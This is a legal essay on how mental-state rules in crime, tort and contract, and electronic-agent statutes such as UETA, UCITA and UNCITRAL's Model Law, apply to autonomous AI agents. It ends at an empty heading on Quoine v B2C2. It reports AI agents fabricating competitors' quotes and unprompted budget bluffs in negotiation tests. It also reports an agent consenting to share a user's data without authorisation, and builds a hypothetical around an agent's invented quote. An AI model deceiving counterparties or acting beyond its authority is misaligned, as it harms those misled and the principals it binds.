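# Agreement, knowledge and intent in law, applied to autonomous AI agents

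## What the law asks about minds, and why AI agents raise a problem

Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind as well as their actions. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel commits theft if she knows whose it is and means to keep it, but makes a mistake if she thinks it is hers, even though her outward actions are the same. Lawyers call the act, its circumstances and its result the conduct element (*actus reus*) of a wrong, and the state of mind that the rule requires the mental element (*mens rea*). Contract law raises a similar question because a contract rests on agreement, which seems to happen in two minds.

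These rules developed for human beings and for companies that acted through them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and acting on a computer without a person approving each step. Companies now use such agents to buy, sell, set prices and write to customers. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. An employee who lies to a supplier knows it, but if an AI agent sends the supplier the same false sentence, there may well be nobody at the company who knew about the sentence. How serious this problem is depends on the rule, because legal rules differ considerably in what state of mind they require and how a court may establish it.

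### Degrees of fault

The best-known American scheme for the mental element in crime comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, wrote for legislatures to adopt. The Code is not itself law anywhere, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a section of that state's criminal code, requires one of the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability for guilt of any murder, felony or misdemeanour.

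Suppose a farmer burns the stubble in his field and the fire destroys a neighbour's barn. He acted purposely if destroying the barn was his "conscious object". He acted knowingly if he only wanted a clear field but was aware that the barn was practically certain to catch fire. He acted recklessly if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the barn, and this was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have acted. He acted negligently if he never noticed that risk but should have, and his failure to notice it was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would have taken. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and if a statute specifies no level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The levels apply separately to each element of an offence, so someone may buy a bicycle on purpose but be only reckless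 about whether it is stolen.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective because they depend on what the person actually wanted or was aware of. Negligence is an objective standard that compares conduct with what a reasonable actor would have done, regardless of what the actual actor had in mind.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can sue, combines purpose and knowledge, which the Code separates, under the single term "intent". Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which a casebook from the legal-education publisher CALI reproduces, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. The standard teaching case is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a small boy, Brian, moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. In the judgment, which Open Casebook's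 *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm* reprints, it was enough if Brian knew that she was substantially certain to hit the ground, even if he did not want her to fall.

Contract law depends less on what the parties actually think than terms such as "agreement" and "intent" suggest. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed a paper agreeing to sell his land and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats the case as a model of the objective theory of contract, under which assent is generally what a party outwardly shows, and private reservations do not matter. A party's actual knowledge can still matter, because the theory exists to protect people who reasonably rely on what others appear to promise. Someone who knows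 that an apparent promise is a joke or a slip of the pen is not relying on it in that way, so courts often refuse to enforce a bargain for a party who knew of the other's mistake.

### Finding a state of mind, supplying one, doing without

Some of these rules require an actual state of mind. Brian intended the fall only if his purpose was to cause it or he knew it would happen. Lawyers use the term "actual knowledge" for what a person was in fact aware of. Judges and juries cannot observe a state of mind directly, so they infer it from what the person did and from the surrounding circumstances.

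Gervais and Nay rely heavily on this practice. They argue that legal intent is better understood as a tool for allocating responsibility than as a report on inner states, which they say it has never been, and that courts may apply it to an AI system's conduct as they do to anyone else's. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court accepted that juries must ordinarily infer intent from circumstances. But *Morissette* is also evidence against their view. The defendant had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he believed the government had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury had to decide what Morissette had really thought. Juries infer intent from conduct to find out what was in the defendant's mind, and the defendant may show that the inference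 is mistaken.

Imputation, unlike inference, treats a person as having a state of mind whether or not he had it. The usual example is constructive knowledge, where the law treats a person as knowing what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI agents should bear legal duties of their own, cites a 1952 New Jersey decision under which a corporation has notice of whatever its records contain, read or unread. Gervais and Nay draw the same conclusion from inference and from imputation, which seems too quick. Inferring intent from an AI agent's conduct assumes that there is something behind the conduct for it to be evidence of. Imputing intent avoids that assumption, but the law then needs a reason to impute it in some cases and not others, and the conduct alone does not provide one.

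Other rules, known as strict liability, require only the conduct element and no mental element. The Model Penal Code allows strict liability for petty offences that it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Copyright infringement is a civil example. Chatterjee and Fromer (2019), in *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, note that the singer Michael Bolton was liable for copying an Isley Brothers song even on the assumption that he copied it subconsciously. Copyright infringement still has a small mental component, because American courts require the copying to be a willed act, which they call volition. For ordinary crimes, the Model Penal Code similarly requires a voluntary act, which excludes convulsions and sleepwalking. It also defines an act as "a bodily movement", which, read literally, excludes everything that an AI agent does.

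Negligence is an objective standard, but it avoids only part of the problem, because a person's knowledge and purpose still matter. Under the Code, a court must judge the negligent person's failure in light of the purpose of his conduct and "the circumstances known to him", and O'Keefe and colleagues observe that reasonableness tests in tort commonly permit the same inquiry. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with an allergy, for example, may be careless or blameless depending on whether anyone had told her of the allergy. A court that measured an AI agent against a reasonable actor would also have to determine what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve. Logs of the system's inputs might answer that, and this is certainly less demanding than proving a guilty mind.

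### What would count as a machine's state of mind

Whether a court could find actual knowledge in an AI system depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) sets out two positions from the philosophy of mind. Realists look for the mental state the subject really has, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists ascribe whichever state gives the most coherent explanation of the subject's behaviour. In the best-known version of interpretivism, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", one treats a system as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. People often do this with chess programs. They say that the program wants to protect its queen, and they usually predict its next move correctly.

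In a poll by the organisers, participants divided evenly between realism and interpretivism about human beings. Most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, though many remained sceptical of ascribing mental states to machines at all. A poll at one workshop is weak evidence of what lawyers in general think. But anyone who is a realist about people and an interpretivist about machines is using "knowingly" in two senses, and would have to explain why a single use of the word in a statute should cover both.

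Chatterjee and Fromer use a different distinction, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, between the conscious and functional properties of a mental state. The conscious property of pain is how it feels, and its functional properties are that injury causes it and that it makes people recoil and cry out. A thermometer and a person both register heat, but only the person feels hot. In humans the two kinds of property nearly always occur together, so lawmakers never had to decide which kind a rule was about.

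Chatterjee and Fromer use copyright's requirement of volition as their case study. Courts have treated a human employee who makes a copy as always acting with volition, and have tended to treat an automated system as never doing so. Chatterjee and Fromer imagine an internet in which a human clerk replaces every computer and copies whatever arrives before passing it on. Under the courts' approach, this slow internet would have volition at every node and the ordinary one would have none, although both do the same thing. They suggest that copyright law needs volition only in a functional sense, perhaps just the capacity to check whether material is protected and to decline to copy it, which software could have.

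From this, Chatterjee and Fromer draw a general hypothesis that they call preliminary. Consciousness may matter where the law treats an actor as a holder of rights or as a responsible agent fit for punishment, while function may be enough where the law is only protecting other people from what the actor does. Fraud is hard to place because the law of fraud both protects the person deceived and condemns the deceiver. At least for civil claims, Chatterjee and Fromer could reply that making a company pay for what its machine did treats the company as responsible, and it is hard to see why that should depend on whether the machine is conscious.

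### Corporations as a precedent

Corporations have no minds either, but courts have convicted them of crimes for more than a century. The Model Penal Code includes them, where relevant, in its definition of a "person". Courts do this through attribution, a legal rule that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its managers had paid to shippers of sugar. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court went further and let a jury add together what different employees knew, so the bank could be treated as knowing something that no single employee knew. Philosophers and lawyers have long criticised such reasoning, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that it survives because its defenders think it useful to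 separate blameworthy companies from blameless ones.

Gervais and Nay take this history to show that law can handle an actor without a mind, and up to a point it can. But attribution moves a state of mind from one party to another, so someone must have that state of mind first. Every piece of the bank's knowledge was in some employee's head. Once an AI agent does the employee's work, there may be no person who has the knowledge. One could attribute the AI agent's own functional states instead, which is roughly what Chatterjee and Fromer recommend. This conflicts with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on acting for others, under which a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. The law can hold a person responsible for what he does with an instrument such as a hammer without having to ask whether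 the hammer knew anything. Chatterjee and Fromer think the Restatement's position may need to be reconsidered.

### The laptop order

An invented case will help keep these distinctions apart. A company tells its AI agent to buy 1,000 laptops for under $900 each. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates and places orders, and no employee reads its messages before they go out. One supplier has mispriced its laptops at $9, and the agent accepts the offer. In another deal, the agent tells a different supplier that a rival has quoted a lower price, though none has. The supplier believes the message and gives a discount.

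All of this is plausible. In the second phase of its Project Vend, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a shopkeeping agent software for tracking its suppliers and orders. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a business simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes while negotiating with suppliers. Gervais and Nay had pairs of AI agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times, with one agent instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. Every session ended in agreement. The agents asserted budget ceilings that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay call this misrepresentation consistent but do not give a rate.

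In the $9 laptop example, there is an offer and an acceptance on the objective theory, and the price is within the company's instruction because it is under $900. But the supplier might ask a court to release it from the contract on the ground that the buyer knew the price was a mistake. The manager who gave the instruction never saw the offer, and the engineers who built the agent had never heard of the supplier. The agent had the $9 price among its inputs, very likely alongside other suppliers' prices many times higher, and it may have generated text remarking on the difference. The court would have to decide whether this amounts to knowledge and, if so, whether that knowledge belongs to the company.

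The invented quote more or less completes the conduct element of fraud, since the supplier relied on a false statement and suffered a loss. The mental element is missing, or at least hard to locate, because no human at the company wanted to deceive this supplier or knew that the message existed. A manager who had read about the Andon Labs test might have been aware of a risk that the agent would make things up, and deploying it anyway could amount to recklessness, but being aware of that risk is not the same as lying. If anything in this story had the purpose of winning a discount with a false statement, it was the software.

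### Four possible responses

The law can respond in four ways, and a legal system may well use different ones for different rules.

A court can look for the state of mind in the human who wrote the program, chose to deploy it or gave it instructions. In the laptop case, the court would ask what the manager and the engineers knew or wanted when they set the agent to work. This approach keeps the ordinary meaning of words like "knew", but it also releases the company whenever no human knew, which gives companies a reason to make sure no human knows.

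A court can also infer the state of mind from the system's behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues think this will often be easy. If an agent repeatedly tries to talk a vulnerable person out of money, they think hardly anyone will deny that it intended, in some relevant sense, to get the money. Gervais and Nay support this view with a second experiment. Across fifty trials, they gave an agent a programming task and sabotaged its tools. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. Courts treat that sort of persistence in a person as a sign of purpose, but it is less clear whether such signs are reliable in a machine. The legal scholar Erin Sheley has objected, in the case of corporations, that jurors' intuitions about how conduct reflects a state of mind are untrustworthy when the actor is not human, and her objection also applies to AI agents. Computer scientists have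 proposed formal definitions of intent partly to replace intuition with something firmer.

An objective standard could replace the state-of-mind requirement. A court would then ask whether a reasonable buyer with the agent's information would have recognised $9 as an error, or whether a reasonable company would have let the agent negotiate unsupervised, and it would not have to decide what the software believes. But this standard would also treat a company that carelessly let its agent deceive a supplier the same as one that told it to, and the law has generally treated those two differently.

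Finally, a legislature can remove the requirement by statute. It can provide that an agent's acceptance binds its principal even if no one reviewed it, or that a false statement in trade is unlawful even if no one knew it was false. This approach is harsh for crimes, because it punishes people who were not at fault. It is much easier to accept for contract formation, and American lawmakers adopted it there early. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999, provides that programs it calls "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews the transaction.

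## How electronic-agent statutes treat agreement

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act answered a question legal scholars had raised a few years earlier about how there can be an agreement when nobody on one side knew about the deal. *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (Allen and Widdison, 1996) describes a merchant who sells widgets through a computer that learns from experience and rewrites its own instructions. A buyer who has never dealt with the merchant asks the computer for a price. The computer checks the stock and quotes a price using a formula it has developed itself. The buyer places an order, and the computer accepts it, dispatches the widgets and debits the buyer's account. The merchant never learns of the sale.

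On the usual analysis, the buyer's order is the offer and the computer's reply is the acceptance. An acceptance must show an intention to agree, and Allen and Widdison ask whose intention this one shows. The computer cannot be a party to a contract, so an intention of its own would not meet the requirement. The merchant can be a party, but he can hardly have intended a sale he did not know about. A program that only its owner can change can perhaps be said to store his intention, as a vending machine embodies its owner's intention to sell drinks at a set price. But this merchant chose neither the price nor the formula, and the program has altered itself since he switched it on.

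Under the objective theory of contract, assent is what a party outwardly shows, so it should not matter that the merchant never thought about a particular sale. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) accepts this reasoning for machines that merely pass on their owners' terms, but not for software that makes offers its user did not know of or predict. Kerr argues that the user's own conduct shows no assent to such an offer. The software may appear to assent, but it is not a legal person and cannot take on obligations.

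Kerr seems to take too narrow a view of conduct. A company that gives an agent its name, a budget and the means to place orders has done something that a supplier can observe and rely on. The company need not have foreseen the particular order, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it need not have foreseen each clause. Allen and Widdison draw the same comparison but point out that a person who signs an unread contract at least knows he is making one. Kerr's objection is stronger for outlandish orders. If the agent agreed to pay a million dollars for one laptop, no reasonable supplier would believe that the company meant it, so the company would not be bound even under the objective theory.

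In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Bockhorst* (1972), as Allen and Widdison recount it, a federal appeals court had already held an insurance company to a notice its computer sent. A motorist let his car insurance lapse and then killed a pedestrian. He sent a cheque to the company's insurance agent and asked for his policy back with retroactive effect. The agent warned the company about the accident, but the computer could not accept this information, so the company's clerks entered only the request. The computer then sent the motorist a notice that his policy was in force again.

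The legal scholar Leon Wein read *Bockhorst* as treating the computer as a competent agent that could bind its principal. Allen and Widdison reply that the court attributed every relevant decision to human beings and blamed the company's staff for failing to enter the accident. The court relied on waiver, which is the intentional surrender of a known right. The company knew about the accident because a person had told it, although nobody there had decided to send the notice. The case therefore supports holding a supplier to a $9 price that its computer sent out, but not the claim that a buyer knows what only its computer has registered.

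Allen and Widdison consider several ways for the law to enforce sales like the merchant's. Legislators could make the computer a legal person, but they would need a register to identify which hardware and software made up that person. Traders willing to register their computers could simply sign an agreement with each other in advance. Courts could hold that the merchant's general intention to honour whatever his computer agreed to is enough. They could also treat the computer like a fax machine and pretend that everything it sends comes straight from its user.

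The fax-machine fiction is simple and gives users a reason to supervise their software, but Allen and Widdison think it is too rigid. In their example, if a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, the buyer cannot claim that the owner has changed his mind about the price. The other party is in the best position to prevent the loss when it knows or should know that a machine's message is not what its user wants. The $9 laptop is this kind of case, except that the party who should have known was also using a machine.

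### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), issued in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The drafters wanted to stop courts from rejecting a transaction merely because it was electronic. They insisted that UETA was not a general contract statute, and they wanted to leave the rest of contract law unchanged.

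UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records independently, without review or intervention by an individual. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works, so it covers both a script that reorders printer paper when the stock falls below fifty boxes and the AI agent that buys laptops.

In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool. They reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They assume that the program can act only within its preset programming, but they expect that this may change during the Act's useful life, and they quote Allen and Widdison on computers that learn and devise new instructions. If agents come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", courts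 may interpret the definition of electronic agent accordingly.

This advice is slightly odd, because an autonomous program already fits the definition. Autonomy casts doubt on the drafters' reason for holding the user responsible, which is that the program is a mere tool. They do not explain what a court should do if it stops believing that. A better reason is that the user chose to deploy the agent and expects to profit from it, which holds whether or not the agent has anything like volition.

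Section 14 contains the rules on contract formation. Under its first clause, the interaction of two parties' electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. This covers the laptop purchase if the supplier also sells through software. The second clause covers dealings between an electronic agent and a human. It gives the example of a person who does something he is free to refuse, and who knows or has reason to know that this will cause the agent to complete the transaction. The drafters have in mind someone who clicks "I agree" to get into a website. The statute does not require the agent to know anything about the person. Under the third clause, ordinary law determines the terms of the contract.

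Section 14 provides that two programs "may" form a contract, so they do not form one every time they exchange the right messages. The section only removes one objection to finding a contract. The drafters explain that it defeats any argument that a contract fails for lack of human intent at the moment of formation, since "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". UETA therefore still requires intention, but the intention comes from people earlier, when they set the machine up and put it to work.

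The drafters' comment that intention flows from programming and use fits the printer-paper script well, because somebody chose fifty boxes as the point at which to buy more. The AI agent's developer trained a general-purpose model and never thought about laptops, while the company that wanted them wrote a one-sentence instruction. Any intention must therefore flow mainly from the use. The instruction gives the company an intention to buy laptops for under $900, which is much the same as the general intention that Allen and Widdison thought courts might accept. But it gives the company no belief about the $9 price, and the drafters' comment does not suggest that knowledge also flows from programming and use.

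Other sections deal with the absence of a human in the same way. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own, so that nobody attributes the record to the machine. UETA also defines an electronic signature as something a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record", yet the comments treat a purchase order that a computer issues automatically, with its owner's name on it, as signed by the owner. The signature matters because American sales law generally requires a signed writing for goods worth over $500, and an order for 1,000 laptops at $9 each comes to $9,000.

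Section 15 provides that a message can arrive "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". If the supplier notices the wrong price and emails a correction to the address the agent uses before the agent accepts, the company has received the correction even though no employee has opened it. This rule about delivery would prevent the company from accepting an offer that the supplier had already withdrawn, but it does not settle what the company knew about an offer that was still open.

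### Who bears the cost of a mistake

If the supplier doesn't send a correction in time, whether it can escape the $9 sale under section 10 of UETA depends on how the wrong price came about.

An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may avoid the error's effect if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly notify the other side that she did not intend to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have benefited from it. The drafters suggest that a company can protect itself by programming its agent to display a confirmation screen. Suppose a sales clerk dealing with a buyer's agent types a price of $9 per laptop instead of $900. If the agent asked her to confirm 1,000 laptops at $9 each, she would lose this special right to withdraw, and nobody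 would have to determine what the agent had understood.

It is unclear whether a clerk acting for her employer can use this rule. Kaner, in *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, written from drafts before the vote on the Act, reads it as open to all individuals, but section 14 expressly includes people acting for someone else and section 10 does not. Kaner also objects that UETA requires only an opportunity to correct the error, not a reasonable one. He cites the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who found that only about 20% of internet users could complete and submit a web form. Kerr similarly expects people to click "yes" on an "Are you sure?" screen before thinking about it.

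The clerk's rule does not apply if the supplier's pricing software produced the $9 price, or if the wrong price was already in the supplier's online catalogue when the agent arrived. The drafters classify an error by an electronic agent as a system error, and section 10 leaves it to the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Under that law, as the drafters summarise it from the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Contracts, a mistaken party can avoid the contract if it does not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

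Although the buyer could make the contract without knowledge, what it knew matters when the supplier tries to get out of it. "Reason to know" is a form of constructive knowledge, so a court could ask whether a reasonable buyer who saw one laptop at $9 and others at $850 would have suspected an error. Most people would say yes. But no person at the buying company saw either price. The court would still need a rule that treats the company as having seen what its agent processed, and UETA does not contain one.

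The two companies would not face this problem if they had agreed in advance to check any price less than half the usual one. If the supplier followed that procedure and the buyer did not, and the check would have caught the error, the supplier may avoid the sale regardless of what anyone knew. This is perhaps the Act's most satisfactory answer, but it only helps parties who planned ahead and had some idea of what might go wrong.

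Kerr was more worried about users whose own agents go wrong. A program may malfunction, and he quotes a 1986 estimate that a million lines of code would still contain about 2,000 faults after testing. It may also work as designed but produce a result nobody wanted. Kerr complains that UETA gives an electronic agent unlimited power to bind its user in both cases. His claim is too strong, since section 10 leaves these errors to the law of mistake. But that law protects the user only in limited circumstances, and a seller who had no reason to suspect a mistake can usually enforce the contract.

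TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes a preliminary working-group memorandum that urged the Act's drafters to treat an agent's operations as its user's acts while preserving defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The Act contains no such list. The drafters were probably wise to leave out unpredictable operation. Nobody can predict exactly what a modern AI agent will do, so a company with that defence could keep its agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones as unpredictable. Defences for malfunction and hijacking are narrower and would have been easier to justify.

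### E-SIGN and UCITA

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000. Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*, finds no material difference between the Act's definition of an electronic agent and UETA's. The federal definition adds that no individual reviews the action "at the time of the action or response", which makes clear that an agent still meets the definition if a manager approves a budget beforehand.

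Under E-SIGN, a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish rightly focuses mainly on this condition, because Congress did not define attribution. The Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left it to existing common-law principles. For the $9 laptops, a court therefore could not reject the sale solely because software made it, but would have to rely on other law to attribute each program's actions to its company. That should not be hard here, because the supplier entrusted its prices to the software and the buyer's agent stayed within its instructions. E-SIGN does not address the mistaken price.

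The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) goes further. The National Conference prepared it alongside UETA for contracts involving software and digital information. According to Kaner, it also covers goods bundled with software if the contract provides for it. An ordinary sale of laptops would therefore fall outside it. Suppose instead that the agent buys 1,000 software licences and the supplier's system has priced them at $9.

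The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), the state's version of UCITA section 206, provides that two electronic agents form a contract if their actions indicate acceptance of an offer. A court can still grant the relief it finds appropriate if those actions resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The supplier would not have to prove that the buyer knew or should have known of the error. The court could infer from the $9 price that an electronic error had occurred, and cancel or perhaps adjust the sale.

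Kerr regarded section 206 as the only provision among the proposals of the time that dealt with computer-generated mistakes, and regretted that nobody had defined "electronic mistake". This is a serious gap. The phrase plainly fits a pricing program that drops two zeros, but it less clearly fits an employee's typing error that the software carried out as entered, or an AI agent that worked normally and made a poor judgment. A buyer with no reason to suspect an error might also lose a good bargain because a judge thought it unfair. Even so, section 206 shows that a legislature can give relief for a machine's mistake without requiring proof of anyone's state of mind.

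Another part of the section is out of date. When a person deals with an electronic agent, the contract excludes any term the person supplied if she had reason to know that the agent "could not react to the term". In 2000 this meant that a customer could not expect conditions typed into the comments box of an order form to become part of the contract. An agent built on a language model can read and respond to a condition such as "price subject to confirmation". A supplier's clerk who wrote that to the buyer's agent would usually have no reason to think the agent could not react to it, so her condition could become part of the contract.

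### The United Nations texts

Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, drafted by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), resembles section 14 of UETA. It provides that a contract formed between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 14 covers input errors that people make when dealing with an automated system. If the laptop supplier were in another country and the convention applied, it would recognise the contract and might help a clerk who mistyped the price, but national law would govern an error by the supplier's software.

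UNCITRAL returned to the subject with AI in mind and adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explains that the law covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" and referred to a system's "actions", never its "decisions", to avoid implying that it had a will of its own.

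Article 7 of the Model Law attributes each action to a person and never to the system. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system for the purpose of carrying it out. UNCITRAL accepts that "purpose" presupposes some awareness of how the system operates and some control over it, but the user need not be aware of the individual operation, and a court need not determine the user's actual state of mind. The court looks objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action, and may consider who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefited and usual trade practice.

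The test suits AI agents better than earlier UNCITRAL rules, which assumed that a company programmed or operated its own system. The company that buys laptops probably rents an agent that another business designed and runs. Article 7 still attributes the purchase to the company, because the company deployed the agent and wanted the laptops. Any claim the company has against its provider is a separate matter. Attribution also does not settle liability or any other legal consequence of the action.

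A party that uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as unexpected actions by systems that work as designed. UNCITRAL made it optional because some states thought their existing law was enough and a special rule might interfere with it.

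If the supplier's software generated the $9 price, article 8 fits the case well. The supplier could argue that it had no reason to expect such a quotation. It would then have to show either that the buyer knew the quotation was unexpected or that a reasonable person in the buyer's situation would have known. Showing actual knowledge leads back to the question of whose mind to examine. Under the reasonable-person test, the court need not ask what the agent understood, because a human purchasing manager who received a quotation of $9 for a laptop would have known. The court does need to decide whether the buyer's "situation" includes information that reached only its agent. That information should count, since otherwise a company could make itself immune by never looking at the offers.

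If a clerk mistyped the price, article 8 does not apply, because it concerns the actions of automated systems. It could protect a buyer whose agent orders 10,000 laptops instead of 1,000. The buyer must show that it could not reasonably have expected this. The seller could argue that the buyer should have expected strange orders, because everyone who uses AI agents knows that they sometimes do strange things, and UNCITRAL itself treats unpredictability as the feature that distinguishes AI from other automated systems. The buyer would answer that it could not have expected this particular order. UNCITRAL gives the buyer some support by telling courts to consider the circumstances of the particular action, but courts will have to decide how specific the expectation must be. The buyer must also show that the seller ought to have known this, and a seller who regularly receives orders for 10,000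 laptops may have seen nothing unusual.

### What these statutes leave to general law

Lawyers and policy groups often say that existing statutes cover AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* finds that laws such as UETA apply to AI systems that shop on a person's behalf, and Proskauer calls the legal foundations of electronic transactions well established. They are right about contract formation. A company would lose under any of these statutes if it tried to escape a purchase merely because its AI agent had made it without any employee's knowledge.

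The American provisions have hardly changed. In March 2026, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* still reproduced section 14 of UETA almost word for word. In July 2026, the history note under the Code of Virginia's version of section 206 listed only acts from 2000. The Model Law is newer, but it has no force until a legislature enacts it.

The statutes leave some matters open, including authority. When an employee exceeds his instructions, a court applying agency law considers whether the employer nevertheless led the other side to believe that the employee had authority to make the deal. A tool has no authority to exceed, so treating an electronic agent as a tool gives a court no obvious limit on what it can attribute to the user. TinyFish describes a 2026 study in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also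 consented, without asking first, to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising, because it had concluded that this was a required step. The user had authorised only the subscription. The consent looks like the user's own if the agent is just a tool, but under the rules for human agents, the website would have to show why it reasonably believed that the user had authorised the sharing.

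UCITA's drafters tried to bring in the rules of agency by attributing an electronic agent's operations to a person who is bound by them "under the law of agency or other law". Kerr thought this achieved little. A program is not a legal person, so agency law does not apply to it unless a statute extends it, and the drafters neither extended it nor specified which of its rules they wanted. Kerr still favoured a solution based on agency law, because it would at least give courts a familiar way to distinguish what an agent was authorised to do from whatever else it did.

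These texts also do not cover fraud. In the second laptop deal, the company's agent won a discount by inventing a rival's quotation. UETA makes every transaction subject to the other law that applies to it, and fraud still depends on whether someone knowingly made a false statement. Article 10 of the Model Law prevents a party from using automation to excuse its failure to comply with the law, but the company could argue that there was no fraud to excuse, because no person knew the statement was false. To recover damages for fraud, the supplier must usually show that somebody did know. Canceling the sale is easier, because a party can often rescind a contract that it made in reliance on an important false statement, even if the other side made that statement innocently.

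UNCITRAL recognized that state of mind would still matter in contract law, and in 2023 its working group considered a separate rule on it. Under the proposal, a party's state of mind about an automated system's actions could be shown by the system's design, including its programming, and by the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. This is close to the UETA drafters' comment about programming and use, but it would have covered knowledge as well as intention. The rule would have worked where a company told its agent to look for pricing errors, since the instruction would show what the company had in mind. It would have done little to help the supplier in the $9 case, where the company gave an innocent instruction and the revealing information arrived only later.

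UNCITRAL dropped the rule because it thought the existing legal requirements, and the situations in which courts might apply them, varied too much for a single provision. It left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case. Singapore's Court of Appeal had already had to do so in 2020, when it considered a claim of mistake over automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate. The court decided the claim by asking what the programmer knew.

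## Quoine v B2C2 and the knowledge of the programmer

Quoine, a Singapore company, operated the cryptocurrency exchange where the trades took place. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) cites an estimate by Quoine's chief technical officer that the company made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. Quoine set its prices with software that collected prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the software to match. The software could no longer obtain outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders for the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

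B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange entirely through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped working if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He started with a very high number, reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether and settled on 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04.

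On the night of 19 April, the shortage of orders caused the exchange's software to flag two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades at 10 or 9.99999 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. The exchange sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

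Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not drawn enough attention to the notice to make it part of the contract. It therefore argued that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Mr Tomita had entered into them by mistake. Simon Thorley tried the case in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) and rejected that argument, and the Court of Appeal agreed by four to one.

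### What the other party must know

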